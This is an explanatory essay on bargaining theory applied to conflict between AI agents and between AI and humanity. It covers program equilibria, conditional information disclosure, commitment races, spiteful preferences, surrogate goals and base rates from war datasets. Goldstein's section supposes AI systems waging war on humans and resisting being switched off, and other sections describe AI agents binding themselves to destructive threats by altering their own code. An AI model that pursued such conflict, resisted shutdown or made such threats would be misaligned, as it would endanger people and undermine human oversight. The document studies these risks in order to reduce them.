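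Now suppose B can prove its strength. The 60 percent B does so and gets 0.60. A can then tell that a silent B is one of the other three, so it offers a silent B only 0.40. At that point the 50 percent B does better by proving its strength too, and the offer to a silent B falls to 0.35. The 40 percent B then has a reason to prove its strength as well. Only the weakest B stays silent, so A knows B's strength in every case and nobody fights.

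The argument depends on several conditions. If proving its strength uses up 0.06 of the stake, the 40 percent B would end up with 0.34 by proving it and 0.35 by staying silent, so it stays silent. That does no harm here, because both silent types prefer 0.35 to war. But if A thinks B may be unable to prove anything, silence is no longer a sure sign of weakness, and a strong B without proof may have to fight.

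Unravelling also requires strong agents to gain from being known as strong. In the example, A gives B a share equal to B's chance of winning. If A could instead make a take-it-or-leave-it demand, it would offer a B with a proven 60 percent chance only 0.5, which is exactly what B expects from war, so B would gain nothing from the proof. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses situations of this kind, in which the informed side does no better when the other side knows everything. The possible equilibria (outcomes in which nobody gains by changing only its own behaviour) vary widely, and are virtually the same as the outcomes that a go-between who knew the secret could bring about by choosing what to pass on. In some of them the informed side does worse than if it could prove nothing. Unravelling is therefore a less reliable route to peace when one side can dictate the terms.

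### Programs that read each other's code

Agents with no secrets from each other can still fail to settle if they can't trust each other's promises. One remedy is a conditional commitment, a binding promise that takes effect only if the other side makes a specified binding promise too.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how software could make such a promise. He used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In his version, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses for them. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and betrays otherwise.

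The same approach works for Fearon's two gunslingers. In the 100-dollar game, a surprise attack was worth 55 dollars, so each player would rather attack than accept an even split. Suppose each player can submit a program that keeps the peace if the other program is identical and attacks if it isn't. When both do this, each gets 50 dollars. If one player submits an attacking program instead, the other program reads its code and attacks too. The attacker then has no surprise and faces an ordinary war with even chances, which is worth 30 dollars.

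Adam Kalai and his co-authors generalised the idea in 2010. As Clifton reports their result, it applies to agents that have no secrets, can make conditional commitments and can base their choices on a shared random draw. For such agents, any efficient outcome that gives each one more than it could guarantee itself alone is an equilibrium. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one agent without being worse for another. Agents with these abilities would therefore have a peaceful equilibrium available in the disputes that lead to war between fully informed states, including those over rising rivals, first strikes and indivisible stakes.

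Tennenholtz's program is fragile, since it would attack a copy of itself that contained one extra blank line. Caspar Oesterheld published a sturdier version in 2019. His program cooperates unconditionally with some small probability, say 1 percent. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. Each step has a 1 percent chance of ending the chain, so the chain stops after about 100 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies it, so both programs cooperate. Against a program that always betrays, Oesterheld's program betrays 99 percent of the time.

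### Revealing a secret on conditions

Tennenholtz, Kalai and Oesterheld all assumed that the players have no private information. In 2022, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton extended the approach to players with private information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives their example of a country that would gladly prove its strength but can't do so without revealing something else.

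The original example uses formulas, and the numbers here are invented to satisfy them. A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is strong. A strong B would win a war 60 percent of the time and a weak B 30 percent of the time, and war costs each side 0.1 of the stake. A could offer 0.5, which even a strong B would accept, and keep 0.5. If A offers 0.2 instead, which only a weak B would accept, it has a 70 percent chance of keeping 0.8 and a 30 percent chance of a war worth 0.3 to it, for an average of 0.65. So A makes the low offer and runs a 30 percent risk of war. With these numbers, A would make the low offer whenever it thought the chance of a strong B was below 60 percent.

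B could invite A's inspectors to measure its army, but they would also learn which of two places is B's weak point. A would gain 0.05 from a sneak attack on the weak point, and B would lose 0.1. A would lose 0.08 by attacking the other place, so it would not attack on a guess. After an inspection, A would know where to attack and would gain by doing so.

The table shows what happens when B is in fact strong.

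| What B does | Outcome | A's return | B's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | War | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Reveals everything, without conditions | Deal, then a sneak attack | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Reveals its strength only | Deal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reveals everything, after A binds itself | Deal | 0.40 | 0.60 |

If B has to reveal everything or nothing, and A makes no promises, B does better to keep its secret and fight. Unravelling fails because of the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a result by Hagenbach and co-authors that guarantees unravelling when there is no circle of types in which each would like to pass for the next. Strength creates no such circle, since the weak want to look strong but the strong don't want to look weak. The location of a weak point does, since a country that is vulnerable in the north wants its rival to think it is vulnerable in the south, and vice versa.

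War becomes avoidable if B can show its strength and keep the rest hidden. The same reasoning applies in Clifton's version, where the secret is a new military technology rather than a weak point. But an agent may not be able to show its strength without revealing the rest. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention a neural network without cleanly separated parts, where letting a rival check one fact could mean letting it see everything.

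The last row of the table shows their solution. B reveals everything only if A first binds itself to give a strong B 0.6 and not to attack the weak point. Each side then gets 0.1 more than it would from a war. Clifton's version uses a lottery instead of a split. The rival first binds itself not to use what it learns about the agent's secret technology. The agent then reveals both its strength and the technology, and the two sides draw lots with the same odds they would have had in a war.

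DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general theorem along these lines. Each agent uses a commitment device, which can be a program, to decide what to reveal and how to act, depending on the other agents' devices. If all the others use the agreed devices, an agent reveals its private information to them and plays its part in the deal. If one agent uses a different device, the others tell it nothing and punish it together. Every achievable outcome, including efficient ones, can then be an equilibrium, as long as each agent, whatever its private information, expects at least as much as it would get if the others punished it.

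Françoise Forges had proved a similar theorem in 2013 for agents that can make commitments but can't prove what they know. Her agents can only reach deals in which nobody gains by lying. The deal in the last row of the table would fail this test if a weak B were due to get 0.3, because it could claim to be strong and get 0.6. B can't do this if A can check the claim. Verification also gets around Fey and Ramsay's result about two sides that are unsure of each other's strength, because that result depends on the weak being able to pose as the strong. If both sides can verify strength, they can divide the stake by their actual chances of winning, which always add up to 1.

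Conditional disclosure can also save resources when there is no weak point to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton use an auction in which both bidders pay their bids, win or lose, much as both sides in a war spend resources. Each bidder values the prize at a random amount from 0 to 1 and knows only its own value. In one equilibrium both keep their values secret, and a bidder that values the prize at 0.8 bids 0.32 and expects a net gain of 0.32. On average, the two bids add up to half of the prize's value to the winner. If both reveal their values under binding terms, the bidder with the higher value can win with a tiny bid while the other bids nothing. The bidder that values the prize at 0.8 then expects a net gain of almost 0.64.

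The theorem treats the devices as abstract objects. The published version, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), shows how programs could stand in for them. The paper's program builds on Oesterheld's and uses a shared random signal so that all copies stop simulating at the same point. If the program cooperates unconditionally 1 percent of the time, a cheater can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

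Reading a program's code could expose the secrets that the program is meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code but can't act outside the box, and they report back only what the commitments allow. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents. The agents need a box that both of them trust, but they don't need a mediator.

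### Whether agents would agree to share

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that agents would agree to exchange information. An agent that knows too little about its rival to settle may also know too little to agree to the exchange. Anything that makes fighting look better than bargaining could also make it look better than disclosure followed by bargaining. For instance, B might worry that even hinting at a hidden advantage would lead A to prepare for it.

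The usual reply is that the uninformed side, A, can move first. A can promise B a larger share if B turns out to have an advantage, and bind itself by building the promise into a successor while B watches. B can then decide whether to accept before revealing anything.

The example above supports this reply. A's gamble was worth 0.65. Suppose A instead binds itself to give B 0.51 if B proves that it is strong and 0.2 if it doesn't, and never to attack the weak point. A strong B prefers 0.51 to a war worth 0.5, and a weak B can't do better than 0.2, so B accepts either way. A now expects about 0.71, and the risk of war falls from 30 percent to zero. So even a selfish A that can dictate terms would want the exchange of information.

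The sceptic's point still holds in a narrower form. A gains only about 0.06 of the stake, so it would rather run the 30 percent risk of war if building the successor, arranging the inspection and guarding against tricks used up more than that. The reply also assumes that B can trust A's promise before revealing anything. A may have to open its own code to earn that trust, and the code can contain secrets. The secure box is one answer to that problem, but it adds to the resources the exchange uses. Disclosure is therefore worthwhile only if it saves more than it uses up, and Clifton lists several practical reasons why early or very complex AI systems might find disclosure hard.

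### A peaceful equilibrium is one of many

The theorems show that agents with these abilities have a peaceful equilibrium, but also many others. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem applies to every achievable outcome that gives each agent at least what it could expect under punishment, and many of these outcomes are wasteful. In the example above, A's original gamble, with its 30 percent risk of war, meets this condition. No agent can leave a bad equilibrium by changing only its own device, because the others' devices would punish the change.

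A and B also prefer different peaceful equilibria. When B is strong, one equilibrium gives B 0.5 and another gives it 0.6. If A commits to giving B no more than 0.5 and B commits to accepting no less than 0.6, they fight, even though each can read the other's commitments perfectly after making its own. Clifton argues that better disclosure and firmer promises can't fully remove this miscoordination, because agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

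DiGiovanni and Clifton make no claim about how often agents would reach the good outcome. They call their framework an idealised standard and note that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 had the transparency it requires. Their theorem implies a rate of conflict far below that of human war only if one also assumes that agents would acquire these abilities before they had serious disputes and would nearly always choose compatible commitments.

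## The view that AI agents would still fight, perhaps more often than states

Clifton and DiGiovanni doubt that real agents would always reach the peaceful equilibrium that their theorem shows is possible. In 2022 they and Sammy Martin wrote a series of essays on the subject for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein reaches a similar conclusion about war between AI and people.

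### Which conflicts remain possible

Clifton classifies the causes of costly conflict between rational agents, building on Fearon's list, which includes private information and commitment problems. He adds miscoordination, or clashing commitments. Fearon assumed that two states would settle on an efficient equilibrium whenever one existed. Clifton assumes only that each agent does what it expects to be best, and both agents may be wrong about each other.

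Clifton argues that the list is complete apart from a few unlikely cases. The theorems on conditional commitment and disclosure imply that agents with no peaceful equilibrium lack one of the abilities the theorems assume. If agents have a peaceful equilibrium and fight anyway, they have either settled into a worse equilibrium or misjudged each other. For example, two hunters who could catch a stag together might each chase a hare because each expects the other to do so. Clifton thinks rational agents would rarely get stuck this way, and he worries much more about misjudgement.

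His list covers every outcome that leaves all sides worse off than they could have been, whether the waste is trivial or catastrophic, so we can't tell from it how many of the remaining failures would look like wars.

### Why agents might not use the tools they have

Clifton gives three reasons why disclosure and commitment might fail even though they would help both sides. One is competitive pressure in the early period of advanced AI, if several systems are gaining power at once. An agent that rivals can't inspect might be able to build a more transparent successor, but that would take time and resources it could have used to get stronger.

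Suppose, with invented numbers, that two agents have even chances of winning a war, that each would lose 0.1 of the stake by fighting, whoever wins, and that the risk of war is 30 percent. Becoming transparent would remove that risk, which is worth 0.03 to each agent on average. But if only one agent does the work of becoming transparent, its chance of winning drops to 45 percent, and the two then divide the stake according to their strength, it loses 0.05, so it does better to stay opaque. If both did the work at the same pace, neither would fall behind, but each would have to trust the other to do its part.

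Another reason is that early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can design successors, examine a rival's inner workings or think ahead about their own future disputes. Clifton argues that during that period they might be little better than humans at solving information and commitment problems. The length of that period matters a great deal, but he doesn't estimate it.

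The remaining reason is that some facts may be too complex to prove. A large AI civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many things that a rival could learn it only by running compute-intensive simulations of what the civilisation would do. The rival might also be unable to check whether the information it received was true. Unlike the other two reasons, this one wouldn't go away as AI systems matured.

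*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also argues that general advances in AI may not solve bargaining failures by default, because these failures come from strategic incentives "rather than a lack of capabilities". For example, a more capable negotiator still has a reason to bluff. The argument applies less to tools that change the incentives, such as a reliable way for agents to prove their strength.

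Partial progress on such tools could make things worse, as another invented example shows. A demands 20 units from B and threatens to do 30 units of damage if B refuses. Carrying out the threat would also lose A 10 units. If A can't bind itself, it has no reason to carry out the threat after a refusal. B knows this and ignores the threat. Now suppose A can bind itself, and half of the agents in B's position would give in. A would gain 20 units half the time and lose 10 the other half, so it makes the threat. When B refuses, the two lose 40 units between them. If A could also see whether B would give in, it would threaten only agents that would, and there would be no damage. Clifton says that the Center's internal modelling supports the claim that a better ability to commit can increase losses from conflict, but that work is unpublished.

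### Demands that clash

Miscoordination can happen even when neither agent hides its strength or breaks a promise. Suppose two agents, A and B, are dividing 100 units, and each can bind itself in advance to a soft demand or a hard one. Each cell of the table shows what A gets, then what B gets.

| | B is soft | B is hard |
|---|---|---|
| A is soft | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| A is hard | 70, 30 | 10, 10 |

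Let q be the probability A assigns to B making a hard demand. A hard demand gives A an average of 70(1 − q) + 10q, or 70 − 60q. A soft demand gives it 50(1 − q) + 30q, or 50 − 20q. The hard demand is better whenever q is below one half. If each agent thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other will make a hard demand, each expects 46 from a hard demand and 42 from a soft one. Both therefore make the hard demand and get 10 each, whereas any other combination of demands would have given them 100 in total.

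Being better able to commit doesn't solve this problem, because keeping their commitments is what makes the agents clash. If they couldn't commit, they would notice the clash and renegotiate.

How often they would clash depends on what they believe. If each is hard half the time and both know it, neither can do better by changing, and they clash in a quarter of their disputes. Clashes become rarer as they become more destructive. If a clash left both with nothing, each would be hard 40 percent of the time at the balancing point, and they would clash in 16 percent of disputes. If each lost 50 units in a clash, each would be hard 20 percent of the time, and they would clash in 4 percent. But these figures assume that their beliefs are accurate. If each would lose 50 units in a clash but thinks the other has only a 15 percent chance of being hard, both will be hard, and they will clash every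 time.

A might not avoid conflict by making its hard demand conditional, so that it backs down if B turns out to have made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains why in a research agenda of April 2026. If B knows that A will back down, B's best choice is to make the hard demand and take 70. Each agent can foresee this and may decide that an unconditional demand is safer. In the Center's example, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done.

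Clifton suggests a hierarchy of commitments, in which agents whose first demands clash move to a second bargaining procedure, and to a third if that fails. This could help, but only if the prospect of another round doesn't tempt them to bargain harder in the first.

### Racing to commit first

The table also shows why an agent would want to commit early. If B can see that A is hard before choosing, B gets 30 by giving way or 10 by fighting, so it gives way. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes agents that care only about consequences as "bullies", since they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and also "cowards", since they will give in to a credible threat. Both traits give agents a reason to commit first. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, but if both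 do it at the same moment, they crash.

Being first here depends on whether an agent learns about the other's commitment while it is still free to respond, not on clock time. An agent therefore has a reason to commit before thinking very hard or learning much about others, even though agents as a group would do better to wait.

Kokotajlo imagines two systems that each decide, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying differently. This could happen if they used different standard formulas for a fair division. Suppose agents A and B are dividing 100 units of a resource, and A can use all of it but B can use only 50 units. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives 50 units to each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain, which gives A about 67 units and B about 33. If A has bound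 itself to fight for the second division and B for the first, their demands add up to about 117 units. Each regards the other as the bully, and when they meet years later neither can back down.

Perhaps an agent could avoid this by adopting a policy of never giving in to threats, so that nobody would gain by threatening it. In the online discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, one participant argued that committing to threats against such an agent would be irrational. The reply was that another agent may already have committed when it expected a different policy. The refusal would then come too late to deter the threat and would only ensure that the other agent carried it out.

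Kokotajlo also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that an AI system could make a devastating commitment simply by altering its own code, and that others would find this commitment easier to believe than a human's. He also argues that some AI systems might be hard to retaliate against or have less reason to protect a reputation. He adds that humans do fight, especially under anarchy.

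These are reasons to expect the conditions to differ, but not all of the differences make conflict more likely. For example, commitments that are easier to believe deter as well as threaten, and an agent that sees a rival's commitment in time will avoid the clash. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome. He hopes, without counting on it, that a system foolish enough to rush into commitments would be too foolish to do much harm.

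### Agents that mind fighting less

Everything so far assumes that both sides dislike conflict. Clifton considers agents that lose nothing by fighting. A purely spiteful agent wants its opponent to do as badly as possible. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent forever than accept a settlement other than the one it wants, so two such agents behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit. He thinks these extreme cases are unlikely, but that milder versions would make the other causes of conflict more dangerous.

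In Fearon's model, if war does damage worth 0.1 of the stake to each side, the bargaining range is 0.2 wide. If each side also counts half of whatever the other gets as a loss to itself, the range shrinks to about 0.07, because the damage to the enemy partly makes up for the damage at home. Without this spite, both sides could be too optimistic about winning, with estimates of their chances that differed by up to 20 percentage points, and still find a deal. With it, a difference of 7 points would be enough to prevent one. If each side counted the other's payoff fully against its own, the range would disappear, and they could fight even if their estimates agreed. An agent that likes gambling also has a narrower range of acceptable deals, because war offers it a chance at the whole stake.

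Training could give an AI system such preferences. If developers keep the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent gains by giving up one point to make its rival lose three. Economists have shown that evolution can have a similar effect. In a model by Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi, which Clifton cites, stubborn bargainers persist in a population because being more rational has its own disadvantages. A system could also learn such preferences from human behaviour. People in negotiations often wrongly assume that whatever the other side gains, they must lose, and a system that observes this might mistake the error for malice and copy it.

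Whether real systems will acquire these traits is an empirical question, which the Center is studying as part of its current work on spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness in language models.

### Making failure less destructive

Agents that can't be sure of avoiding clashes could agree in advance to make a clash less damaging. This is the idea behind safe Pareto improvements, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's term for changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever strategies the agents would otherwise have used. Agents with incompatible demands have failed to agree on a fair division, but they don't need to agree on one to make these changes.

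One version is to bargain as usual but honour the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. Armies that sent out single champions to fight had a similar idea. In another example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, agent A demands half of the influence over a future AI system, while agent B demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Each could keep its demand but commit to struggling for control without the device if the demands clash and the other has made the same commitment. They would then still fight, but without destroying everything.

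A surrogate goal does the same for threats. Suppose Bob lets an AI agent run his business, and Alice threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking it unless Bob leaves the market. Bob can design the agent to mind Alice burning 100 dollars as much as it minds the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses 100 dollars but Bob loses nothing. For this to work, Alice has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money. She also needs a reason to switch threats, so the Center proposes making the agent care slightly more about the burned money than about the advertisements.

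Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, ran the first experiments on whether language models can follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and compared how often the model gave in to each. Simply instructing the model worked poorly. Training the model on its own answers to the ordinary threats worked much better, as did using three separate prompts: one to detect a money-burning threat, one to rewrite it as the ordinary threat, and one to respond to the rewritten version with no indication that it had been changed.

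They also tested whether the models started protecting money in situations that had nothing to do with threats. The three-prompt method changed behaviour there by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for the trained models. The models were fairly old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 refused to do the rewriting in nearly half of the scenarios. More importantly, the agents could only give in or refuse, and the experiments didn't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and change its target. The experiments show that an agent can be made to respond in the right way, which is necessary for the proposal but far from sufficient.

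A deeper problem is that making clashes less damaging may encourage harder bargaining. In the game above, suppose that a clash left each agent with 25 units instead of 10. If both still made hard demands half the time, their average return would rise from 40 to about 44. But a hard demand is now less risky, so the balancing point moves from 50 to 80 percent. The agents then clash in 64 percent of disputes and average only 34 units, less than the 40 they averaged before the change.

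Researchers at the Center know about this problem and expect agents to join such a scheme only if joining doesn't lead the other side to demand more. They are still working out what that condition should be. For instance, an agent might demand 60 percent whether or not its opponent joins, but it would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known from the start that the opponent would stay out. In 2024 DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each agent would want to take part, and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. They assumed that the agents commit independently, can verify how the others would have responded to different commitments, and don't expect opponents who stay out to bargain harder against those who join.

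The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default but doesn't think this is close to certain. Early systems, or the people in charge of them, might make crude commitments that rule out such improvements. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in a war that had left no humans to ask. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that making each system do what its developers want wouldn't solve bargaining failure between systems, and that developers can't safely leave that problem to the systems.

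### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

Goldstein uses Fearon's model to ask whether AI systems would go to war with humans. He considers systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. He leaves out vastly stronger systems because they wouldn't bargain with us. He argues that the conditions that usually keep disputes between people peaceful may be missing, and he concentrates on three of them. Each of his conclusions would need to be checked before being applied to conflict between AI systems.

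The first concerns measurement. Goldstein points out that a score on a multiple-choice test is little help in predicting who would win a war, that nobody can fully explain how AI systems reach their decisions, and that they often behave unpredictably in new situations. There would also be no past AI-human wars to learn from. He recognises that the difficulty of predicting the winner doesn't have to cause disagreement, since both sides could be equally unsure. But AI systems and humans may analyse the evidence differently, and human leaders may refuse to believe that AI systems could ever be serious opponents.

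In Goldstein's version of the model, war destroys a share of the prize. If that share is a fifth, the two sides can find a deal unless their estimates of the AI side's chance of winning differ by more than 25 percentage points. Suppose the AI systems are 99 percent sure of victory, while humans think the odds are even. The AI side will insist on about 79 percent of the prize and the humans on 40 percent, so there is no deal.

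Some of this would not apply between two AI systems. Neither would have a human leader's prejudice about machines, and they would fight at similar speeds with similar weaknesses. Two copies of the same model would probably read the evidence in the same way. Systems trained by different companies might not, and they would also have no past wars to learn from. Neural networks would remain hard to interpret too, unless AI systems became much better than people at interpreting them.

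Goldstein's argument about power shifts applies more directly. He expects AI systems to improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps to speed up their own improvement. Humans would then have a reason to strike before the balance of power moved further against them. Some disputes might also resemble the one over the strategic ridge, for example if an AI system wants the right to improve itself or humans want a reliable way to switch it off.

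Rapid progress shifts the balance of power between AI systems only if one pulls ahead of the other. Suppose that a system's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. If two equal systems both double their strength, each still has a 50 percent chance, but if only one does, its chance rises to 67 percent. By Powell's condition, a sudden shift of 17 points would make war certain if war would destroy a tenth of everything at stake, but not if it would destroy a fifth. Rapid progress would therefore be most dangerous if breakthroughs came to one system at a time and rivals couldn't quickly copy them.

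Goldstein's last argument is about keeping a war limited. Enemies often respect limits that both can recognise without discussing them, such as a river, a border or the rule against using nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called such natural points of agreement focal points. In Goldstein's example, limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and total war 0.1. A side that wages total war against a restrained enemy gets 0.3 and the enemy gets nothing. Restraint is therefore a side's best choice only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint too. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory of their own, so Goldstein fears that the two sides would have no matching limits to respect.

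Two AI systems would at least resemble each other, and might agree to spare each other's data centres or backup copies, but they would have no history of doing so. This argument is mainly about how far a war would escalate once it started, so it bears more on how bad AI wars would be than on how often they would happen.

Goldstein suggests several ways to make war less likely, including better tests of AI capabilities, limits on how fast those capabilities grow, trade between humans and AI systems, and a territory for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica. Several of these would also reduce the danger of war between AI systems, though better tests would help only if rivals could see and trust the results.

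Neither Goldstein nor Clifton estimates how often bargaining would fail. Goldstein finds a "significant chance" of war and thinks that its usual causes would be especially strong between AI and humanity. If he is right, bargaining would fail more often than in human disputes with similar stakes, though he measures neither rate. Clifton argues that even extremely capable systems may sometimes fight, and he could be right even if they fought far less often than states do.

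### Replies to Goldstein

Sceptics ask why war should become more likely when one side is more rational than any human government. Goldstein can answer that one side's accuracy doesn't help if the other remains overconfident, but this answer is much weaker when both sides are capable AI systems.

A commenter on the online summary, *Will AI and humanity go to war*, disputes his starting point. The commenter thinks a dangerous AI system might be more like a hurricane or an asteroid than a rival, so no one could negotiate with it. If so, the bargaining model wouldn't apply, and the rarity of war would give humans no reassurance. The objection matters less for conflict between AI systems, as long as each can understand and respond to the other's offers.

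In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) says that Goldstein, Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne, in a related paper, fail to substantiate their claim that extremely powerful AI systems would engage in destructive conflict with humanity. They respond by defending the view that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours. But Fearon's model starts with conflicting goals, so the case for war also has to show that bargaining would fail.

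## The view that the record of past wars gives a starting estimate

The bargaining model is compatible with almost any rate of war, so some forecasters start from how often similar past disputes led to war and then adjust for differences in the new case.

*Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) defends this method for crises between states. Rao, who studies international security at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, compares a forecaster to a doctor with a pale patient. A good doctor asks how often patients of the same age, with similar blood pressure, medical history and symptoms, turn out to have the feared illness. Troop movements and ultimatums matter too, but a forecaster who predicts from them alone is treating the most visible facts as all the evidence.

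The argument can apply to parties that aren't human, but only if the new case resembles the old ones. People who apply the method to AI disagree about which old cases to use.

Optimists use a very broad set of cases. They point out that powerful agents with clashing goals usually end up trading with, avoiding or ignoring each other. Criminal gangs and rival companies mostly look for new markets instead of trying to destroy one another. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without eating their young, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. People could probably wipe out jellyfish, but they find it easier to swim elsewhere. Optimists also argue that greater capability needn't change the odds, because an agent that gets better at destroying its rivals also gets better at avoiding them or working with them.

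Critics answer that war and imperialism are common in human history too. They compare advanced AI to the Europeans who arrived in the Americas, or to the first humans on a new continent, who greatly harmed many of the species already there. Some optimists reply that engineers design AI systems, whereas natural selection made species into competitors.

Both sides are mostly discussing AI and humans, and their answers depend largely on which cases they count. People and plankton are at peace because neither wants anything from the other, and counting such pairs can make peace look almost universal. Counting colonial conquests can make war look too common, because one side was often so much stronger that it had little need to bargain. The most relevant cases for bargaining between AI agents are those in which both sides want the same thing and each can hurt the other.

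Nobody appears to have published a numerical rate for conflict between AI agents. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk regard such conflict as one of the worst dangers of advanced AI, but they haven't publicly estimated how often it would happen. For now, any numerical estimate has to be based on counts of human conflict.

### Wars per year and per pair of states

The best-known count of wars comes from Correlates of War, an academic project. It defines an interstate war as sustained fighting between the armed forces of two or more states that kills at least 1,000 people in battle. The project lists 95 such wars between 1816 and 2007, or about one every two years. If wars began at random at that rate, at least one would begin in about 39 percent of years.

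The project's other lists include more of the violence. Correlates of War's *COW War Data, 1816* has separate lists for interstate wars, civil wars, wars between a state and a non-state opponent outside its borders, and wars in which no state takes part. Many colonial conquests are therefore missing from the interstate list, so a forecaster who uses only that list leaves out much of the critics' evidence.

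The interstate list also stops in 2007, but this hardly affects the long-run average. If ten more wars had begun by the end of 2025, the total would be 105 in 210 years, which is still one every two years.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) keeps a more current record with a lower threshold, counting a conflict once it causes 25 battle deaths in a year. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), the number of conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. The eight include those between Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and India and Pakistan. Civil wars and other conflicts involving at least one state brought the total to 65, of which 13 killed at least 1,000 people in battle during the year.

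A rate per dyad-year also depends on the number of pairs of states. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, so the eight conflicts of 2025 amount to about one for every 2,300 pairs. There were far fewer states in the nineteenth century, and the pairs for every year from 1816 to 2007 add up to very roughly 800,000 dyad-years. The 95 wars therefore amount to about one new war in every 8,400 dyad-years.

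This treats the Second World War as a single event, even though dozens of pairs of states were at war for years. *cow_war_inter*, a version of the Correlates of War data for the programming language R, has a separate entry for each pair of opponents in each year of a war. It lists every pair twice, once from each side, so its 1,932 entries represent 966 dyad-years of war. On this measure, about one pair in 830 was at war in an average year. Unlike the first rate, which measures only how often wars break out, this one also depends on how long wars last and how many states join them.

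Most of the pairs in these calculations had no reason to fight. A study of African ethnic groups comes closer to counting pairs that might have had one. James Fearon and the political scientist David Laitin published *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* in 1996, partly in response to the impression that neighbouring ethnic groups were always on the verge of violence. They compared the number of violent clashes in Africa between 1960 and 1979 with the number that could have happened, and found about 20 out of some 38,000, or roughly one in 2,000.

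Unlike Indonesia and Bolivia, these groups lived close together and competed for land, jobs and political power, yet violence was very rare. This is better evidence for the optimists than peace between parties with little to fight over. However, the figure covers only violence between groups, not rebellions or civil wars, which Fearon and Laitin counted separately. The groups also lived inside states, which could sometimes punish people who attacked their neighbours.

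### Wars per dispute and per crisis

Rao argues that the rate of war across all pairs of states is almost useless for prediction, because two given countries very rarely fight. Rao says that starting from that rate "makes almost every warning look hysterical". An analyst wants to know what usually happens after troops have moved or leaders have issued ultimatums.

The Correlates of War project provides one way to find out. Correlates of War's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* lists every case from 1816 to 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. All wars count as disputes of this kind, but most disputes don't become wars. Figures in an article by Maoz, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0*, imply that there were about 2,450 disputes up to 2010. With 95 wars, that is a rate of 3.9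 percent. (The war list ends three years earlier, but it records no wars after 2003.)

Gibler, Miller and Little, in *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, changed more than 72 percent of the entries in this list and recommended removing 373 disputes altogether, some because they found no military incident and others because the dispute belonged with another one. Removing that many would raise the rate to about 4.6 percent. The political scientist Douglas Gibler and his collaborators have since compiled a new record from about 35,000 historical sources. *Project compiles 200 years of conflict data* (2023) reports that they found about 1,900 confrontations between 1816 and 2014, of which 80 to 90, or between 4 and 5 percent, became wars. So the share of disputes that end in war barely changes, even though the researchers disagree about thousands of details.

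Many of these disputes were minor, and they are hard to separate from the dangerous ones. Some researchers keep only the disputes in which soldiers died. The International Conflict Data Project's *Do Not Select on Fatal Conflicts!* objects that this rule excludes the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Berlin Blockade and the 1938 crisis over the Sudetenland, a German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia that Hitler demanded. The rule would keep a 1965 clash over stray sheep in which two Turkish soldiers died, and a 1931 firefight that began when Bulgarian soldiers misunderstood and shot a Greek soldier who had crossed the border to tell them about some wandering mules. The Correlates of War data also have no death toll for more than a tenth of disputes, and the International Conflict Data Project found that eleven of these had killed more than 999 people.

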